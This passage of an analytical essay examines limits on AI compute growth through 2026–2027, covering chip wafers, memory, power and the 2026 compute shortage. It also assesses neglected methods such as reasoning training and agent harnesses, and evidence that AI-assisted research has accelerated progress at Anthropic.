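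AI companies then moved to newer chips, which left less room to expand the supply of logic chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have been switching their main AI chips to 3-nanometer technology. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output that year and 86% in 2027, including the general-purpose processors and networking chips that AI servers need. At that point, taking every remaining wafer would raise AI's supply by only about 16%.

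Smartphones are the main remaining source of wafers for AI chips. If phone makers gave up 5% of their 3-nanometer wafers for 2026, TSMC could make roughly 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If they gave up 25%, it could make about 700,000 more. Phone sales were already weakening in March because more expensive memory had raised phone prices, so Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to free up some wafers.

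Older production lines can also help. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, and is moving work between chip generations where it can. But high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors, already made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while phones made up 21%. If all of TSMC's phone business turned into high-performance computing, that category would grow by less than a third.

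Memory is harder to redirect, because high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same storage, and close to four times in the newest version. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of that year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. If manufacturers used the same wafers to make high-bandwidth memory, they would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues considered a fall of 10% to 15% more likely, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

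Memory makers may not want to switch to making more high-bandwidth memory. It used to have higher profit margins than ordinary memory, but the shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that its margins are now at least as high. AI companies would probably have to pay more to get a larger share of production. Each new AI chip also uses more memory than the one before, so the same supply is enough for fewer chips. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, has 50% more memory than the first chips of the previous generation, Blackwell.

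Once AI has taken what chip production capacity it can from other products, the growth of its chip supply will depend on total production. If production keeps growing as fast as TSMC's 2026 revenue, and computing per dollar improves at the 25% rate Davidson used, AI compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year. With Davidson's 22% for production growth, it would grow about 1.6-fold. Either would be a clear slowdown from 2.6-fold.

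### What limits growth now

The main limit has moved several times since ChatGPT came out. Chiam and colleagues report that chip packaging and data center power both held companies back in earlier years. In 2025, the tightest limits were packaging and high-bandwidth memory. By March 2026, packaging was easing, and the main shortage was of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, with memory close behind.

TSMC has been getting more output from its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3-nanometer lines to run at more than 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some production steps to other fabs. They thought TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for two years because it had nowhere to put more machines.

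Clean rooms are scarce because TSMC was late to recognize AI's value. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. AI companies therefore had to wait through TSMC's long recognition lag and then through the lead time for new fabs.

TSMC is now building nearly 20 fabs, though not all of them will make AI chips. It usually stops adding capacity to a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometer technology:

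| New 3-nanometer fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for next-generation 2-nanometer chips in 2027, 张 reports. Apple and other phone makers will use some of that capacity, which should leave more 3-nanometer wafers for AI.

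These fabs will add supply, but demand is rising too. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

Power seems to be a less immediate limit for the industry as a whole, though it can still delay individual sites. TSMC sends its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers, and Wei said in October that the results were good and that cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, because it would lose a great deal if its customers had nowhere to use its chips, but Wei also had a reason to reassure investors.

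Power could become the main limit again as the new fabs open. Anthropic projected in July 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The five largest data centers that Epoch AI tracks would together hold about 9 gigawatts of computing equipment at their full planned size. The industry would have to find most of the remaining power for hundreds of smaller sites, or for large ones that are still at an early stage.

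The evidence on chip supply became less clear in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips in the preceding weeks. In the last week of November, the rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, but that of the slightly less powerful B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Older chips also became more expensive.

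A few weeks of unsold servers could mean that customers will not pay the latest prices, or that sellers have the wrong chips in the wrong places. Neither would give TSMC or the memory makers more clean-room space. The supply of logic and memory chips is still the most likely limit on expanding AI compute several times over, though demand might limit ordinary purchases over the next few months.

### The shortage of 2026

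In 2026, demand for AI grew faster than the industry could build. Chiam and colleagues tried to rent small clusters of chips from every smaller cloud company they knew and found that other customers had already reserved everything. Even chips almost two generations old were becoming more expensive. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $6 billion in February alone, and Chiam and colleagues believed it would have risen further with more compute.

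AI companies also rationed their computing capacity. In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits sooner at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate plans. It had already lowered a default setting for Claude's thinking. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant was growing rapidly.

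Scientific American asked Heim why the companies limited use instead of charging more. He said they preferred limits because everyone could then keep using the product, but he expected prices to rise eventually. A software company can normally accept ten times as many users at short notice. But if ten times as many people each use an AI product ten times as heavily, its developer needs close to 100 times as much compute.

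Chip rental prices had already risen sharply by May, and they rose again in the fall. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the gap between the supply of AI computing power and demand for it. It calculated that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests if they all ran the open model Kimi K2.6. For very long requests, such as those from AI agents working on software, they could produce 500 million. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

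Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it grows 3.4-fold. If all requests were short, supply would start at five times the highest estimate of demand, and demand would catch up in about a year and a half. If all requests were very long, the highest estimate of demand would already be eight times supply. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because some of the growth in demand comes from small models that need much less compute per token.

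A simple model shows what this difference in growth could do to prices. Suppose that supply and demand start in balance, and that a 1% rise in price reduces use by ε percent. Then, after a year,

$$\text{price multiple} = \left(\frac{\text{growth in demand}}{\text{growth in supply}}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

If demand grew tenfold and supply grew 3.4-fold, prices would rise 2.9-fold with an ε of 1 and 1.7-fold with an ε of 2. They would rise less if companies also rationed access or served each user with fewer chips. Epoch AI expects many everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, which are improving so quickly that these users may not notice much difference.

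A sudden increase in spending on frontier AI would probably have similar effects, because every new buyer would compete for the same wafers and memory. A lab that already had chips or long-term contracts would have an advantage over a newcomer with the same money, which might have to wait for the next fab to open.

The first of TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs should begin volume production in the first half of 2027. Turning wafers into finished chips takes four months and installing them takes a few more, so the fab will probably not add much compute until late that year, about a year and a half after Claude's users began to run into their limits.

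## Researchers, experiments and neglected software methods

A lab can try a different training method on the chips it already has, without waiting for new chip factories or power lines. Neglected methods could therefore, in principle, produce a jump in capability while hardware is still scarce.

The earlier example of developers who spend billions on larger models but only millions on the software around them follows a 2023 argument by Paul Christiano. He was writing about *agents*, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. He expected companies to close the funding gap once agents looked profitable, and then to make the easy improvements quickly.

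Small fields are cheap to enlarge. A large technology company can easily afford the $495 million needed to raise a $5 million budget 100-fold. Doing the same for a $5 billion budget would cost $495 billion, and if the money was for chips, nobody could supply enough of them.

Christiano did not claim that agents were certain to be such a field. He thought their success depended largely on technical factors, regardless of funding. The argument also fails if existing models are too weak to benefit from the neglected method, because the gains then require better models.

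### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It requires no extra training, yet the paper that made it well known appeared 19 months after the one that introduced GPT-3. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak treats this as a case of people learning very late that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. Some critics of Christiano argued that the delay had drastically slowed progress.

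Christiano replied that several people came up with the idea within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the idea did not yet work very well. In his view, it became popular when larger models such as Google's PaLM made it useful, so the neglect caused almost no delay.

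*Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that the technique works only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and often makes smaller models worse. GPT-3 had 175 billion, so its users could probably have benefited from the technique earlier. The loss from this delay was likely small, since hardly anyone else had a model that large.

### Reasoning models

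OpenAI introduced o1, the first *reasoning model*, in September 2024. Its training included *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. The model learns to write long chains of thought, so it uses more computation per answer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra *pre-training*, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, would have raised scores as much as reasoning training did. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute as it used. Across several tests and pairs of models, estimates ranged from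 no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about tenfold. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. Reasoning training was therefore worth almost a year and a half of scaling, a large gain for a cheap method but well short of a jump. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking, which a developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much. The tenfold figure also comes from mathematics and science tests, where answers are easy to check. Reasoning models showed little improvement at creative writing or at guessing a photo's location.

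Whether developers could have made this gain years earlier depends on how the training works. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training process then adjusts the model according to each answer's *advantage*:

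$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt gets at least one right answer in *k* attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the group has 16 answers, a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81% chance of producing at least one right answer to learn from, compared with 1.6% for a model that succeeds one time in 1,000. The same method can therefore look useless on a weak model and powerful on a strong one.

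DeepSeek's researchers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students. The method began to work when they moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

But DeepSeek also applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024. It chose this model because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's answers. With the method, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 contest, while its ordinary version scored 7.9% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. This is good evidence of neglect, since a developer could have nearly tripled a small model's score before OpenAI showed that the approach worked.

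Other developers soon copied DeepSeek. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects their results, some of which appear below with DeepSeek's own.

| Base model, after reinforcement learning alone | Parameters | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-7B | 7 billion | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 77.9% |

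The difference between the top and bottom rows gives a rough idea of how much a stronger base model adds, though the training also differed. Xiaomi's result shows that a base model's strength depends on more than its size. Newer models had probably seen more worked reasoning during pre-training, which would make them easier to improve.

Money alone might not have ended the neglect much sooner. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that the new training stage had used little compute. DeepSeek's researchers also tried two more elaborate methods. One scored each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible answers, as AlphaGo searches through moves. Neither worked well enough to use in large-scale training. Someone with a large budget in 2022 would not have known which of these methods to fund.

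Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already check their work and backtrack, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only on tasks that pre-training had not covered heavily and that were at the edge of the base model's ability. If either account is right, a lab cannot improve its models far beyond their base models' abilities by spending more on reinforcement learning.

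Estimates of overall software progress vary even more widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, for pre-training alone, was threefold a year. But a reader of the paper objected that most of the difference comes from a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later developers could easily match with far less compute.

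### Coding agents

Coding agents seemed to improve suddenly at the end of 2025. In October of that year, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the enthusiasm for them exaggerated. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) reports that by late January he believed they had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025".

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls what happens after each step. If developers have neglected harnesses, a better one should make the same model much more capable.

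METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by comparing the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with its own general-purpose ones. In the simplest of METR's harnesses, called ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. METR measured how long a task each combination of model and harness could handle, then recalculated the comparison on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. METR's agents worked alone, so the commercial harnesses may do better in ordinary use, where a person often checks the work.

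Better models, by contrast, raised scores substantially with the same harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of a set of software problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The choice of harness also mattered less with newer models. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Opus 4 and 4.5.

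Most of the improvement in coding agents therefore came from the models, but some of it may have come from a training method that developers had neglected. DeepSeek's researchers said they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1, released in January 2025, because testing each attempt took too long. R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model. If other labs had the same problem and solved it during 2025, this training helped improve the new models, and developers had neglected it because experiments were slow, even though they knew that coding was valuable.

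Harnesses may matter more for larger projects. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with mini-SWE-agent and with a more elaborate harness. The elaborate harness mainly helped weaker models when the task was to repair a reported fault, but stronger models gained more when building a whole program, because weaker ones could not reliably handle the extra complexity.

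Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent separately. Better file-handling tools and assistant agents with narrow jobs helped most consistently. General-purpose assistants, and software that shortened the agent's record of its work, sometimes made results worse. Together, the features raised the scores of two strong models by 7.4 and 6.2 percentage points. Gains of this size are useful and cheap, but much smaller than the improvement between generations of Claude.

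### How much ability still goes unused

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" in a different sense, to mean the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* measures this gap by comparing typical users with the heaviest ones. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that OpenAI talks about the gap to avoid admitting that it has no clear fit between its product and what customers want. Either way, closing the gap would spread the use of existing capabilities without advancing the frontier.

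For the frontier, the relevant reserve is what a lab could get from its best model by trying harder. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for this reserve in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study conducted at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In their main experiment, they gave models 5 million to 30 million tokens per task, between ten and 1,000 times the usual limits, and let them submit multiple answers. Scores in advanced mathematics and several other areas kept rising as models used far more tokens than the usual limits allow. Newer models generally reached higher scores when they had more tokens, so a test with a fixed token limit can increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

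Some of this reserve would be hard to use. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, which nobody can do for an unsolved problem. And a lab that uses 100 times as many tokens on each task needs chips to produce them, so the shortage of hardware limits this method too.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined whether better harnesses let models solve new problems or only solve the same ones more often. They compared success on a single attempt with success on at least one of many attempts. A better harness can improve the first much more than the second. For example, if it raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2% to 20%, a single attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

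On a test of predicting criminal charges, a 20-billion-parameter model with a better harness scored 16 percentage points higher than a 120-billion-parameter one on the first attempt, but four points lower after 64 attempts. The small model had solved 53 problems at least once with its original harness. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and seven others, so most of the gain came from solving the same problems more reliably.

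Reliability can still have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish about 60%. Users could easily see that improvement as a new ability, and it may be part of what Karpathy noticed in December 2025.

### Hiring researchers

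People usually learn to train frontier models by working on one, which takes years, so a lab with new money can hire experienced people quickly only from other labs.

Competition for researchers became intense in 2025. That June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. The same month, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI.

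These deals moved experienced people between employers but didn't increase their number. The deals may still speed up progress if someone moves to a lab with more chips or brings a method that the new employer lacks. Bringing such methods mostly helps followers catch up.

Even if a lab could hire everyone it wanted, progress would not rise in proportion, because researchers duplicate each other's work, need time to coordinate and share the same chips. A simple way to describe this is

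$$\text{speed of research} \propto N^{\lambda}$$

where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is less than 1. If λ were 0.5, a lab with ten times as many researchers would work about three times as fast. Christiano thought in 2023 that the people trying to scale up AI were already running into steeply diminishing returns.

If only ten people at a lab work on a neglected field such as agents, the lab can assign 90 more from other projects, and many of the easy improvements will still be available to them. The lab can do this only once for each neglected field, and the projects they leave slow down in the meantime.

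### Trial runs and experiments

Some delays would remain even with unlimited staff, because a lab has to study the results of one trial run before it starts a larger one. Berg and Ho think this may have slowed the development of GPT-4.5.

Suppose a lab wants to train a model with 500 times as much compute as its last one, and increases compute no more than tenfold at a time. It needs trial runs at 10 and 100 times the old compute before the final run. If each run takes 100 days and staff need 60 days after each trial to study the results and fix problems, the project takes 420 days, or almost 14 months. The lab could save time by stopping trials early or skipping one, but it would risk wasting the final run, which is the most expensive.

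OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on expanding the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Smaller models are quicker to experiment on, which makes this approach attractive when researchers have many untested ideas.

Experiments also take a lot of computing. Kim and colleagues tested each of 40 versions of one harness on 300 questions, with 128 attempts per question, for a total of about 1.5 million attempts. They used a small model, and the same test on a frontier model would cost far more.

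Researchers cannot always save money by testing ideas on small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes algorithms that help at every size from those that help only at large scale. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Chain-of-thought prompting, however, often made small models worse, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on the first two models it tried, though it later worked on another small one. If DeepSeek could have afforded to experiment only on those first two, it would probably have given up on the method.

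### AI that does research

AI could ease the shortage of skilled people more than hiring can. A new employee may need years of experience, but a lab with an available chip can start another copy of an AI researcher in moments.

The harnesses that Kim and colleagues studied are an early example, because an AI agent wrote them. The agent's software, Meta-Harness, lets it read earlier versions of a harness, their scores and records of their failures, and then propose a new version. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and never found the page about the producer in 128 attempts. The agent's version used the results of the first search to choose the second, and answered correctly 122 times.

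This is the cheap, unglamorous work that Christiano thought developers might be neglecting. If AI agents do it routinely, fewer easy improvements will remain when investment later surges. But on the hardest questions, none of the agent's 40 versions allowed an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 32-billion-parameter one that used the original harness.

Evidence on how much AI helps human programmers is unclear. METR (2026) repeated an experiment that had found AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In the repeat, returning developers worked an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, with wide margins of error. METR considers the results unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the true gain is likely larger.

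Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to OpenAI's Codex software between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work. The estimates could be wrong, and a large change to a program is not necessarily important.

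Faster programming speeds up only part of AI research. If people's work takes up a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes that work *x* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/x}$$

Suppose that half of a project's time goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the people ten times as fast, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project finishes about five times as fast.

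METR also begins to worry about AI automating AI research when it speeds up researchers tenfold. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged the risk over the next six months to be low if trends continued. It could not rule out a sudden break in those trends, possibly from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. AI systems doing research might make such a breakthrough more likely, but they would compete for chips with the experiments needed to find it.

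## What happened at the frontier after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 is the closest thing to a real test of the argument for a jump. For several years before the release, a few labs had been scaling up language models quickly while most investors and governments paid little attention. If sudden recognition makes frontier capability jump, it should have jumped after the release.

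### A change in awareness

ChatGPT itself was a small technical advance. OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, trained it further for conversation, and put it on a free website. Outside developers could already pay to use closely related models, and those who had used them learned little new about AI from ChatGPT, but millions of other people saw what it could do for the first time.

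OpenAI already had a much stronger model when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had finished training GPT-4 that August, and it released the model in March 2023. Since frontier capability includes unreleased systems, GPT-4 was probably the frontier by the time ChatGPT came out. The public saw two striking advances within four months, neither of them funded by the money that ChatGPT attracted.

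The episode is a useful test because awareness changed far more than the technology did. The test is imperfect, though, because anyone who decided to invest in mid-2023 had also seen GPT-4 and was responding to an improved system as well as increased publicity.

### Spending and chips

The main trends responded at very different times, and some did not respond at all:

| Trend | What changed | Delay after ChatGPT |
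|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five largest cloud and internet companies | Steeper slope | A little over a year |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | A surge, then steady growth | Within about a year |
| Compute in the largest training runs | No clear change | – |
| Cost of the largest training runs | No clear change | – |
| Frontier capability | A step up and a steeper slope | Almost two years |

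The five companies' capital spending stayed at about $150 billion in 2023, then began to climb. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, five times the 2023 level, which works out to average growth of 1.7-fold a year. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will rise another 44% in 2027, to $1.09 trillion. That is less than half the percentage increase expected for 2026. If the estimate is right, the slower growth would fit a catch-up ramp.

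Chip purchases changed sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023. The five companies' total spending was flat in 2023, so they probably paid for many of their chips by cutting or postponing other purchases, which a company can do only until it has nothing else to cut.

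### The largest training runs

Training compute shows no such surge. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing four- to fivefold a year, and now estimates fivefold a year for language models since 2020. Because that trend covers the years before and after ChatGPT, it could hide a modest change in the growth rate, since fourfold growth before and sixfold after would average about fivefold, but not a lasting hundredfold jump.

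Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released 28 months later, used about 25 times as much, so compute grew about fourfold a year. GPT-4 was large for its time, which makes the growth after it look slow. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that ChatGPT made the largest training runs grow faster.

Some of the growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has risen 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of scaling since 2018. A developer can train for longer without buying more chips, but Epoch AI estimates that beyond about nine months, it would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms.

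### Comparing dollars with dollars

In Davidson's model, spending on the largest training run grows at a continuous rate of 97% after wake-up, or 2.6-fold a year. Fivefold growth in compute is a continuous rate of 161%, which seems much faster. But a dollar buys more operations every year, so cost grows more slowly than compute:

$$\text{growth in cost} = \frac{\text{growth in compute}}{\text{growth in compute per dollar}}$$

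Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, so 5-fold annual growth in compute implies that costs grow about 3.7-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of individual models and found slower growth, about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

| Spending on the largest training run | Growth per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues' estimate, from 2016 | 2.4-fold | 88% |
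| Davidson's model after wake-up | 2.6-fold | 97% |
| Calculated from compute growth since 2020 | 3.7-fold | 131% |

The 3.7-fold figure may be too high, because developers can also get more operations per dollar by switching to less precise arithmetic. The 2.4-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper, so it leaves out the most expensive runs.

Davidson's rate falls between the two, so spending on the largest training runs was already growing at roughly his post-wake-up rate years before ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that the few organizations training these models already believed in them and could still afford the runs without convincing many other people.

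Companies' total compute budgets, which also cover experiments and serving customers, have grown faster than his rate. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, equivalent to continuous rates of 139% and 110%. Anthropic's figure partly reflects a small company catching up with a larger one.

### Capability

Frontier AI progress sped up, but not when ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

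To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI had to compare models that had taken different tests. It assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. Epoch AI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the actual results. The units come from this formula, so a gain of ten points at the top of the scale may not mean the same thing as ten points at the bottom.

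Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's early data, tested how well each curve predicted the following six months, and repeated this as more data came in. On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

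The first reasoning model, o1, came out 22 months after ChatGPT, and progress over the following year may have come close to a jump. Reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, that increase equals about ten months of ordinary progress. Adding a year at two to three times the old pace gives a total of 2.9 to 3.9 years of progress at the old pace, which is around the three-year cutoff for a jump.

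That estimate applies mainly to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is also weak evidence that investors' money caused the gain, because the first reasoning models needed only a little extra training compute. Bigger budgets may have helped indirectly by paying for more researchers and for experiments that failed.

METR defines an AI's *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019, models' time horizons doubled about every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year), and that pace did not noticeably change when ChatGPT came out. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth has been faster among models from 2024 onward, and the latest estimate is a doubling about every three and a half months (about tenfold a year).

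Some tenfold increases in time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so a model can go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This could exaggerate progress while models were passing through the easy range, but it cannot explain why growth has stayed fast now that the best models handle tasks that take people many hours.

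### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a further acceleration. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

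The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did earlier, which makes this a ramp. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

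The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The lower figure may be a better guide to frontier capability, because that depends on the best system from any company.

The shape of the rise is uncertain too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up when it introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, with the same pace of progress before and after. Scores from unreleased models make that hard to believe. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a step at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. Part of the apparent doubling may therefore have come from Anthropic's decision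 to train a larger type of model.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

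Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose that compute adds *c* to capability each year and better algorithms add *a*. If *c* stays the same and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

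$$\frac{2(c+a) - c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the factor, or four to nine times. Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

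A company could hardly get this acceleration from hiring. If research speed grew with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would need 100 times as many researchers to work ten times as fast. If Cotra's estimate is anywhere near right, spending on salaries did not cause the acceleration.

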